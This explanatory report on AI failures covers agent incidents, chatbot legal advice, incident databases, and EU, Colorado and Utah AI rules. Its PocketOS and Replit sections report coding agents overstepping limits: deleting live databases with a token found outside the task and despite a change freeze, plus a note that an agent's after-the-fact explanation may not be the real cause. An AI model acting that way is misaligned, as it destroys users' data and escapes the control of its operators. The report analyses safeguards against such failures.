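Most firms could easily pay a single award of this size, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. Compensating 1,000 customers for a loss like Moffatt's would cost about $650,000. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies.

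### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A chatbot that only answers questions can do harm when someone believes a wrong answer. In an AI agent, the model also takes actions, such as running commands, so it can do harm before anyone has read its output.

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with a cloud host called Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a long post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and Railway gave its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). They agree on the main steps:

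1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a login credential that did not match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
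4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's API carried it out immediately.

The deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume that held the live data, along with the recent backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

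Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters such as a fire in a data centre, and used them to recover the data on Sunday. Its chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then the rental firms had lost a day's normal business.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a confession. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This may be true, but a model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real cause, so the record of commands is better evidence.

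### Limits on what an agent may do

Several ordinary safeguards could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless. None of them depends on the model behaving well.

| Safeguard | How it works | What happened at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent's token allows only the actions that its task needs | A token for managing web domains could also delete data |
| Separate test and live systems | Nothing the agent can reach from the test system works on the live one | The agent found a token that worked on both |
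| Approval | A person confirms any action that is hard to undo | One command was enough |
| Delayed deletion | The host hides the data first and erases it later | Railway delayed deletions from its dashboard, but not from its API |
| Independent backups | A recent copy sits elsewhere, behind a different login | The recent backups disappeared with the volume |

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Railway replied that it also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that its website did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If PocketOS needed a token to manage domains on its live service, one limited to that service could still have allowed the service's data to be deleted, unless Railway also restricted which actions the token allowed.

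An approval step works only if the agent cannot complete it. An agent can type "DELETE" into a box as easily as a person can, so Crane proposed confirmation by text message or email. Email confirmation would fail if the agent could read the company's email. A person who has to confirm 200 harmless steps a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes more sense to require approval only for deletions, payments and messages to customers.

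PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. The agent's reply quoted one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule did not literally cover a command to a cloud host. A broader rule might have helped, but a model can disregard any instruction in its prompt. The agent could not delete data with a token that lacked permission to do so, even if it ignored its rules.

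The same weakness appeared in July 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent evidently still had access to make them. More recently, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a TV show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

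### Who should have prevented the deletion

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards, and Railway for its tokens, backups and instant deletion. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane instead.

There is a good case against all three companies. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane did not know how powerful the token was, but PocketOS could have kept an outside backup without knowing that. A nightly copy stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to at most a day of bookings, whatever the cause. Railway was the only company that could add a delay to its own API, and its dashboard already had one. Cursor ran the agent and was in the best position to stop a deletion command before it left the customer's computer.

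Railway changed its system within days, announcing on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). It has also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes protect every customer, including those who have never thought about agents, and PocketOS could not have achieved that by being more careful.

But 48 hours is short for a small firm that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed. Such a firm needs an alert that reaches somebody on a Saturday, or its own backup.

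Railway also recommends connecting agents through a service that uses short-lived tokens, offers a fixed set of tools, and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. This limits the damage an agent can do, but Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong time.

The heat-pump firm can apply the same principles without a programmer. If it uses an assistant to book appointments, the firm can ask the vendor to let the assistant add calendar entries but not delete them, and to try new features on a dummy calendar first. An employee can export the real calendar every evening. If the assistant then adds false bookings, staff will have to remove them, but they can check the export to see where technicians are supposed to be.

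### Two directors who asked ChatGPT

A company can also get into trouble with an AI tool that it hasn't connected to anything. Drebber and O'Connor, two directors of the Australian company Lanmar, used ChatGPT for advice on removing a fellow director, Landes. ChatGPT treated the removal as an employment law matter. Landes objected in writing that he was a director, not an employee, but the two continued, according to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*.

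On 10 July 2026, the New South Wales Supreme Court ruled that two company directors had oppressed Landes, a shareholder (Cole and Cooper, *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*). Oppression in Australian company law covers conduct that is unfair to a shareholder. Courts can order a range of remedies, and this one ordered the directors to sell the firm. Justice Ashley Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on corporate law, and noted that the directors had not taken legal advice.

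ChatGPT gave advice about dismissing staff, which would be useless for removing a director who is not an employee even if every detail were correct. Checking each statement would not have revealed this problem, and a non-lawyer might not know that a different body of law applied. Landes's objection was the best clue the directors had, because it contradicted the assumption behind the advice.

Lanmar had no chatbot to test or vendor to question, but it could have checked with a lawyer. A firm that lets staff use general chat tools could write a short list of decisions that need professional advice first, such as dismissing someone, removing a director or responding to a lawsuit. Staff could still use the tool to prepare questions for the lawyer, which might reduce the legal bill.

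The directors were liable for what they did to Landes, and they probably would have been liable even if the bad advice had come from a friend. Unlike Air Canada's customer, they used the tool to make a decision about someone else, and that decision harmed Landes first.

### How incident databases collect cases

Two public databases collect many of these cases, but they work differently. People submit incidents to one of them, the AI Incident Database, which a board of experts manages. Each entry links to news coverage, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). An entry can include several reports, and the Replit deletion has five while the PocketOS deletion has three. One of those three, Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the date of the deletion as Friday 25 April, but 25 April 2026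 was a Saturday.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automatic system. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident if AI contributed to actual harm, a hazard if it could plausibly have done so, or neither. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and checks whether the event is already in the database.

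The OECD does not verify the news reports, and its monitor summarises each event when adding it, so early errors can remain. The OECD's 27 April entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", although Railway had recovered the data the day before. Early coverage included Crane's post, written when he still believed three months of bookings were gone.

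Some researchers have used these databases to distinguish companies that develop AI from those that deploy it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents. Big technology companies were involved in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation played both roles. If these percentages describe the same set of incidents, big technology companies were involved in only about 8% of the rest. This may be partly because reporters name the company the victim dealt with and do not know whose model it used.

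In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They had language models identify the provider and deployer in each, using the EU AI Act's definitions. Two models agreed more closely on providers (0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) than on deployers (0.66 to 0.84). The databases' own labels can also mislead. For one incident at Meta, the AI Incident Database listed the hackers who exploited the company's AI system as deployers alongside Meta.

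The researchers then compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. In half of the 1,901 incidents they could compare, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents. The comparison covers only companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so it leaves out most small firms and all city offices. Failures at those firms and offices become public mainly when a customer, an employee or a journalist reports them.

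### Why the counts cannot give a failure rate

American law requires the aviation industry to report incidents, a contrast that the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* draws with AI. Without such a duty, the number of entries depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

The databases supply only the number on the left. To see how much the other numbers matter, imagine two chatbots, one with 20 entries in a database and the other with five.

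| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 20 | 5 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 500,000 |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 2 | 10 |
| Share of failures reported | 1% | 10% |
| Actual failures per million conversations | 200 | 100 |

Chatbot A has four times as many reported failures as chatbot B, but B has five times as many per conversation. If B belongs to a city and reporters test it often, a larger share of its failures may be reported, and A could actually fail twice as often per conversation. In practice, outsiders seldom know how many conversations a chatbot has had, and nobody knows what share of its failures goes unreported.

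That share is probably small for mistakes like the one Air Canada's chatbot made. Moffatt noticed the error, had a screenshot and spent 15 months pursuing a refund, eventually claiming $880. Most customers would have given up much sooner, and some would never have learned that the chatbot was wrong. Hospital reporting has a similar gap when nobody records that a chatbot drafted the note that led to an error.

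Trends over time are hard to interpret for the same reasons. More entries can mean that AI has become less reliable, that more people use it or that newspapers cover it more. In November 2024, the OECD also switched to language models for sorting events, and it has been reclassifying older cases to match, so part of any change around that date may come from the method.

The entries are more useful as a source of test questions. A firm can search them for products like its own, read what went wrong and try the same thing on its system. Based on Moffatt's case, the heat-pump firm could ask its assistant whether a customer can claim under the warranty after paying another company for the repair, and check the answer against the warranty sheet.

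## A startup preparing for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires firms to prepare for failures, for instance by keeping logs, putting someone in charge of oversight and reporting serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that covers listed uses such as hiring and access to benefits. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a startup that chose to prepare early for the Act, although none of its current products is high-risk.

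The company makes software that trains and guides workers in industrial settings. It has about ten people in development and related roles, and it uses foundation models that other companies trained. It already held two international certificates, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management. These certify that an organisation has suitable policies and procedures, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each product.

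Jarvers, who ran the study, was also the company's AI governance officer and the one person responsible for turning the law into tasks for the developers. Until then, the company's AI governance had consisted mostly of what Jarvers knew and documents that colleagues rarely opened.

### Ninety minutes for 14 requirements

Jarvers reduced the parts of the Act that concern developers to 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner worked through them in a 90-minute workshop, the most time that management thought it could spare. The officer fitted it into an already scheduled strategy meeting. Participants wrote down what they already did about each requirement, suggested what to add, and placed the suggestions on a chart of impact against effort.

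Some requirements needed almost no new work. The product's chatbot already had a recognisable name, an AI icon and an opening message that warned of mistakes, so checking and documenting its AI disclosure took about two hours. The developers had also designed the product so that people reviewed the AI's output.

The engineers wanted logging anyway, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a model's inputs and outputs, in about 32 working hours over two days. The chief technology officer refused a third day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. Engineers can now trace a reported error, but the logs identify only the customer's organisation. For certain high-risk systems, the Act requires logs to identify the person who checked the output.

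Three requirements ended up in a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit", for high effort and low impact:

- **Technical documentation:** The officer and three developers spent about eight hours drawing diagrams of the system, which cover only part of what the Act asks for. The Commission's promised short form for small firms had still not appeared, so the team did not know whether to write the long version.
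- **Data governance:** The rules are mainly about training data, and a team that trains no models struggled to see what they required of it.
- **Risk management:** Developers already look for risks when they test and review code, and they thought a formal process would mostly serve auditors.

The developers rated the diagrams' benefit beyond compliance as negligible, which is understandable in a team of ten who all know the system. But the people who most need such documents are new employees who join after a colleague has left and customers trying to find out why the product failed, and neither group was at the workshop.

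### What eight answers can support

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements "compete with product quality improvements for limited time and resources". All eight worked at one company that cared unusually much about governance, so the result does not show how common the view is elsewhere. Even if they had been a random sample of startup developers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to almost 100%.

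The description is still believable for this company. The survey asked for names, and the colleague responsible for governance ran the workshop, both of which would tend to make people more polite about governance. The logging project is better evidence than the survey because the customer's deadline cut it short.

The study offers weaker evidence on whether the workshop helped. One participant wrote afterwards that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil". But Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tracked the follow-up work for only eight weeks. They also had no comparison group, so the officer might have achieved as much by assigning the tasks without a workshop.

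### Providers and deployers

A firm's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The startup is therefore a provider, even though it trained none of the models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's wording with this year's amendments marked.

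A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own brand on one, modifying one substantially, or turning another kind of tool to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains. The last of these is easy to do by accident. A recruiter who starts ranking applicants with a general-purpose chatbot could make the firm responsible for the testing and documentation of a high-risk system. (Becoming the provider of the underlying model is much harder, because of the one-third compute test.)

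The original provider must then help the new one by sharing known failure modes and giving technical access for testing, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that in its terms of use, which would leave the recruiter's firm with the duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them.

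### What makes a use high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because the Act lists its use. The listed uses include exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The Commission gave more detail in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines count tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, provided the tool materially influences it. The Act makes exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover software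 that only converts CVs to a common format, but not for systems that profile people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The heat-pump firm's assistant is not on the list. An assistant that helped the same firm choose which technician to hire would be.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the rules by 16 months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

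A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching requirement, but without a standard it has to work out the details alone. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), they published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

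| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Two bans added, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Weakened |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deep fakes | 2 August 2026 | Date unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
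| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

In December 2026, a small deployer has few duties under the Act. It must avoid the banned practices, which could include buying a video-interview tool that claims to read applicants' emotions. It also has a duty concerning its staff's AI literacy. The Act originally required firms to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. The European Commission proposed moving this duty to governments, but the final text left it with firms and required only that they take measures to support literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The heat-pump firm could sensibly start by having staff spend an hour looking at wrong answers about warranties.

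The provider of a chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the heat-pump firm's provider is its vendor. Deployers have to label deep fakes and some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A council that publishes an AI-written notice about flood defences does not need to label it if someone has reviewed the text and the council takes editorial responsibility.

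The high-risk rules may not apply to many hiring tools even after December 2027. If a system was on the market before that date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors that build on an LLM will probably have to replace the model within a year or two, when its provider retires it. The amended article does not mention a change of model, so a deployer cannot be sure whether replacing the model would make the rules apply to its tool.

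### A recruitment firm, duty by duty

A hypothetical recruitment firm with 15 employees uses a vendor's tool to rank CVs, and the tool runs on another company's LLM. The firm is the deployer of the AI system and the vendor is its provider. The table shows what the Act will require of the firm if the tool falls under the new rules, and what the firm would need from the vendor to comply.

| Duty | What the firm does | What it needs from the vendor |
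|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Uses the tool only for the jobs and languages they cover | Clear instructions that include known weaknesses |
| Human oversight | Gives a trained recruiter time and authority to overrule the ranking | Reasons for each rank and a way to change it |
| Input data | Supplies an accurate job description and complete CVs | A list of CV formats that the tool misreads |
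| Logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Logs it can export, with the model's version |
| Monitoring | Compares the rankings with recruiters' own judgement | Notice before the model changes |
| Incident reporting | Suspends the tool if it presents a serious risk, and reports this | A contact who will investigate |
| Informing people | Tells applicants that the tool helps to assess them | A plain description of how it works |
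| Explanations | Explains the tool's part in a rejection if the applicant asks | The main factors behind the rank |

Human oversight is the hardest of these to do well. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 20 CVs that the tool ranks highest. The recruiter then chooses the shortlist without having looked at the other 280 applicants. Reading a random 20 of those as well, at three minutes each, would take an hour. If 14 of the 280 deserved a place on the shortlist, the sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one. Repeating this for several vacancies would show whether the tool regularly overlooks good candidates.

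The firm can check for some kinds of bias without collecting sensitive data. It could submit 30 CVs twice, changing only the names to suggest a different sex or ethnic background, and see whether the rankings change. The Omnibus also allows deployers to use real people's sensitive data to look for bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, so the name test is more practical for a small firm. If the tool consistently ranked women lower, that would probably count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The firm would have to tell the vendor immediately, and then the authorities.

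The vendor may not know why the ranks moved, since another company trained the model. The Act requires the vendor and its model provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. That should help the recruitment firm indirectly, but the firm is not a party to the agreement and cannot itself demand anything from the model provider.

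### Rights assessments for public bodies

A city's personnel office that used the same tool would also have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do this for most listed high-risk systems. The rule also covers companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A recruitment agency that works for private employers is exempt.

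The assessment describes how and how often the office will use the tool, who it could affect and how it might harm them. It also covers human oversight and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The office then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products.

Many offices will already have a data protection assessment of the same tool, and the Omnibus lets them refer to it instead of repeating it. The EU's AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire. This will save work in describing the tool and its data. These offices would still have to consider matters a privacy review can overlook, such as whether a qualified applicant with an unusual career has a fair chance.

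### Relief for small firms

The Act makes several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. The Omnibus extends some of these concessions to companies with up to 749 employees, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

Small providers can use a shorter form for technical documentation, once the Commission has produced it. They can scale their quality management to their size, and those without partner or linked companies can simplify parts of it further. If the AI Office sets up an EU-level sandbox, small firms will also get priority access to it and could test a product there under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

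Small firms also face lower maximum fines. A large company that neglects a deployer's duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is whichever is lower, so the recruitment firm, with a turnover of €2 million, could pay at most €60,000.

Apart from the fines, nearly all of this helps firms that build AI systems. A 15-person deployer has the same list of duties as a bank with 15,000 employees because the EU, unlike Colorado, has no exemption for small deployers. Small councils get even less help because they generally do not count as enterprises, though the Commission must consider local authorities' needs when it writes guidance on high-risk systems.

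### What compliance might cost

The European Commission estimates the additional cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The additional cost depends on what a firm already does. The startup met the disclosure requirement in two hours only because its designers had done the work earlier.

The Commission's range is 1.2% to 2% of annual sales for a company with a turnover of €2 million, and about a hundredth of that share for one with a turnover of €200 million. The number of customers also matters. A vendor that sells its tool to 200 recruitment firms could recover €40,400 by charging each firm €202, while a startup with a single customer could hardly pass the cost on.

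The startup's records allow a rough independent comparison with the Commission's figures. Its three documented tasks took 42 hours, an average of 14 each, and the workshop took another 12 hours of staff time. If all 14 requirements took 14 hours each, the total including the workshop would be 208 hours. At an assumed €60 an hour, that comes to about €12,500, roughly half the Commission's lower figure.

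The startup's true cost would almost certainly be higher. Two of the three tasks only partly met their requirements, and the estimate leaves out upkeep and most of the officer's preparation. The company had also already paid for its two ISO certificates. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think the Commission's estimate is too high.

Both figures are for building a system, whereas the recruitment firm would mainly need to write a procedure, train its recruiters, run the name test and read a sample of low-ranked CVs every month. Forty hours in the first year, or €2,400 at the same hourly rate, seems a reasonable guess, though an unhelpful vendor could easily double that.

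### Whether small firms should have lighter duties

The EU's main argument for relief is that administrative work is a greater burden for smaller companies. A large company can spread the salary of a compliance lawyer over dozens of products. The startup had one governance officer, and drawing diagrams took its developers' time away from testing. Strict rules could also drive buyers towards the largest vendors, which can afford the paperwork but do not necessarily make better tools.

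A rejected applicant loses the same job whether the recruitment firm has 15 employees or 15,000. If a small firm fills 100 vacancies a year with 300 applicants each, its tool ranks 30,000 applications a year. If 500 such firms use the same tool, one fault could affect 15 million applications a year. Small firms are also less likely to have someone who would notice the fault.

The number of people a system affects is a better guide to how much care it needs than the size of the firm. But some duties matter more to applicants than others. A shorter documentation form does them little harm if it still lists the tool's known weaknesses, but they lose protection if nobody checks the CVs the tool ranks low or tells them about the tool.

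The startup's engineers similarly valued the requirements that helped users or themselves and resented those that seemed to help only auditors. Their view helps identify paperwork that could be cut, but as Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge, outsiders need evidence to oversee companies that have their own interests to protect.

The Omnibus postponed the documentation requirements along with those for human oversight and notice to applicants. Until December 2027, applicants have to rely mostly on data protection and discrimination law, and they may not find out that a tool ranked them.

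### A chatbot for questions about the Act

Small firms that cannot afford a lawyer may ask a chatbot what the Act requires. *TESSA* (Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for this purpose. The chatbot is a version of ChatGPT with custom instructions, a guide to the Act, a list of AI uses with their risk categories, and human-approved legal updates. It works out the user's role and the risk category before it gives advice. The researchers put 100 questions to TESSA and to ordinary ChatGPT, both running on the same model, and a lawyer who specialises in AI reviewed the answers.

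| Lawyer's assessment of 100 answers | TESSA | Ordinary ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fully matched the expected answer | 71 | 70 |
| Partly matched | 27 | 30 |
| Wrong or misleading | 2 | 0 |
| Strong on legal alignment | 53 | 67 |
| Strong on clarity | 99 | 92 |
| Strong on suitable governance advice | 84 | 76 |
| Strong overall | 59 | 75 |

TESSA was clearer and gave more practical advice, but the lawyer preferred ordinary ChatGPT on the law and overall. This is disappointing, especially because the expected answers came partly from a guide that TESSA had access to. Its score of 99 for clarity also may not reflect how clear small-business owners would find it, because the only reviewers were a lawyer and a researcher.

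A preliminary review assisted by a language model was much more lenient than the lawyer's, giving full marks to 90 of TESSA's answers and 83 of ChatGPT's. (The paper gives ChatGPT's figure as 87 in one place.) The lawyer downgraded many of these answers because they left out a condition or a duty. An owner without legal training would probably miss the same gaps.

Both systems were also consistent, with 98 of the 100 questions getting stable answers over three runs, so asking again is a poor way to find a mistake. The recruitment firm could use either chatbot to draft questions for its vendor or a lawyer, and ask it to name the article behind each duty so that somebody can read the original. The firm should be especially careful with dates. Sillberg and colleagues tested the systems between April and June 2026, when the hiring rules were still legally due to start on 2 August 2026. The start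 date is now 16 months later, so a chatbot that still gives the August date is wrong.

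## Colorado's exemption for small firms and Utah's supervised pilots

The EU gives small deployers lower maximum fines but the same duties as large ones. Two American states have tried to adjust the duties. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have excused some firms with fewer than 50 employees from its most demanding paperwork, but the state replaced the Act before it took effect. Utah suspends specific rules for individual companies of any size, for a limited time and under supervision.

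### Colorado's duties and the exemption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI used in "consequential decisions", such as whether a Colorado resident gets a job, a loan, housing, health care or an essential government service. It mainly aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats people unfairly because of a characteristic such as race or sex.

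*SB 189* (Rice, 2026) compares the 2024 Act with its successor. The 2024 Act required a deployer to have a risk management policy and assess the impact of its system every year. The deployer had to notify people before using AI in a decision about them. If the decision went against them, it had to explain the main reason, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, offer an appeal to a person.

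A small deployer did not have to run a risk programme, conduct an impact assessment or publish a statement about its AI, according to FPF (2024), the Future of Privacy Forum, an American policy organisation. It still owed people notice and an appeal. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, lists four conditions that the deployer had to meet for as long as it used the system:

- It employed fewer than 50 full-time equivalent staff.
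- It did not train the system on its own data.
- It used the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed.
- It gave consumers certain information from an impact assessment.

The last condition depended on the developer, since a small firm with no assessment of its own would need the developer's. The ban on firms training with their own data would have made them hesitate to fine-tune. A firm could also lose the exemption by hiring its 50th employee, even if its AI had not changed.

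### A 20-person lender and a 200-person bakery chain

Suppose a lender with 20 employees uses a vendor's tool to score 10,000 loan applications a year, and a bakery chain with 200 employees uses a similar tool to screen 600 job applications. If each tool wrongly marks down 2% of applicants, the lender's errors affect 200 people and the bakery's affect 12. The 2024 Act would have required an annual impact assessment from the bakery, but not from the lender if it met the exemption's other conditions.

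The lender's applicants could still have appealed, and ordinary discrimination law applied to the lender regardless of its size. But an applicant who appeals knows about only one refusal. Someone has to compare many decisions to notice that the tool marks down everyone from one neighbourhood, and the exemption removed the duty to make that comparison.

The condition about training would have removed the exemption from some risky lenders. A lender would have lost it if the vendor had fine-tuned the tool on the lender's old loan decisions, from which the tool might have learned the biases of past loan officers.

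Most of the bakery's other AI would fall outside the Act. Forecasting how many loaves to bake doesn't involve a decision about a consumer. A chatbot that answers questions about allergens would probably be exempt too, because both the 2024 Act and its successor exclude information chatbots with an acceptable use policy. If a wrong answer about nuts put a customer in hospital, food safety and liability law would apply instead.

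### The dispute over the Act

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and companies worried about cost. Some in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado.

As in the EU, supporters of relief cite the burden of paperwork on small firms, while opponents cite the harm to people those firms' tools reject. The example of the lender and the bakery supports the consumer advocates' position, though a yearly assessment would be hard to justify for a café that screens ten applicants.

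In 2025 legislators proposed wider exemptions. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have broadened the existing exemption by changing its limit on employees. Another bill would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, as well as local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents. It would also have narrowed consequential decisions to those about employment or public safety, so the law would no longer have covered the lender's loan decisions.

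The case for helping small local governments assess AI tools is stronger than the case for exempting them. A county of 30,000 people may have no one who can assess a tool, but its residents cannot apply for benefits in another county instead. The population limit would have exempted the governments least able to find faults in a tool from any duty to check for them.

### What is in force in December 2026

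Colorado first postponed the Act from February to 30 June 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court, and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws added to the uncertainty. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the Act. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). So in early December 2026, Colorado deployers have no duties under either law. The attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by 1 January (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). Rice notes that the attorney general has said he will not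 enforce the law until the rulemaking is finished.

The new law has no exemption for small deployers. The table compares their main duties.

| Duty | 2024 Act, large deployer | 2024 Act, exempt small deployer | New law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | Yes | No separate duty, but discrimination law still applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
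| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, with less detail |
| Explanation and correction after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review by a person | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |

The 20-person lender therefore has lighter duties under the new law, which has no small-firm exemption, than it would have had under the old law with its exemption. It must keep records for three years, but it gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The legislature removed the costly duties for firms of every size. This solves the small lender's problem, but it also means that large lenders do not have to give borrowers the protection of an impact assessment.

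Size could still matter when the lender reviews a refusal. A firm with two loan officers might argue that rechecking every refusal is not "commercially reasonable", and the attorney general may have to settle by rule how far that argument applies. The new law also bars most contract clauses that would make a vendor cover a deployer's liability for discrimination, or a deployer cover a vendor's, so a Colorado lender could not rely on an indemnity like Everett's for such claims.

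### How Utah grants relief

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that normally enforces the rule also signs the agreement. The relief can be an exemption, a cap on penalties or time to correct a violation, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. In return, the company accepts safeguards and reports what happens, so the state can decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

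A company first submits a proposal of two to ten pages. If the office is interested, the company writes a longer one, typically 20 to 50 pages, on how the product works and could fail. Outside experts review it, and the office tries out the product. For generative AI, the company must also supply the test cases it used to provoke failures.

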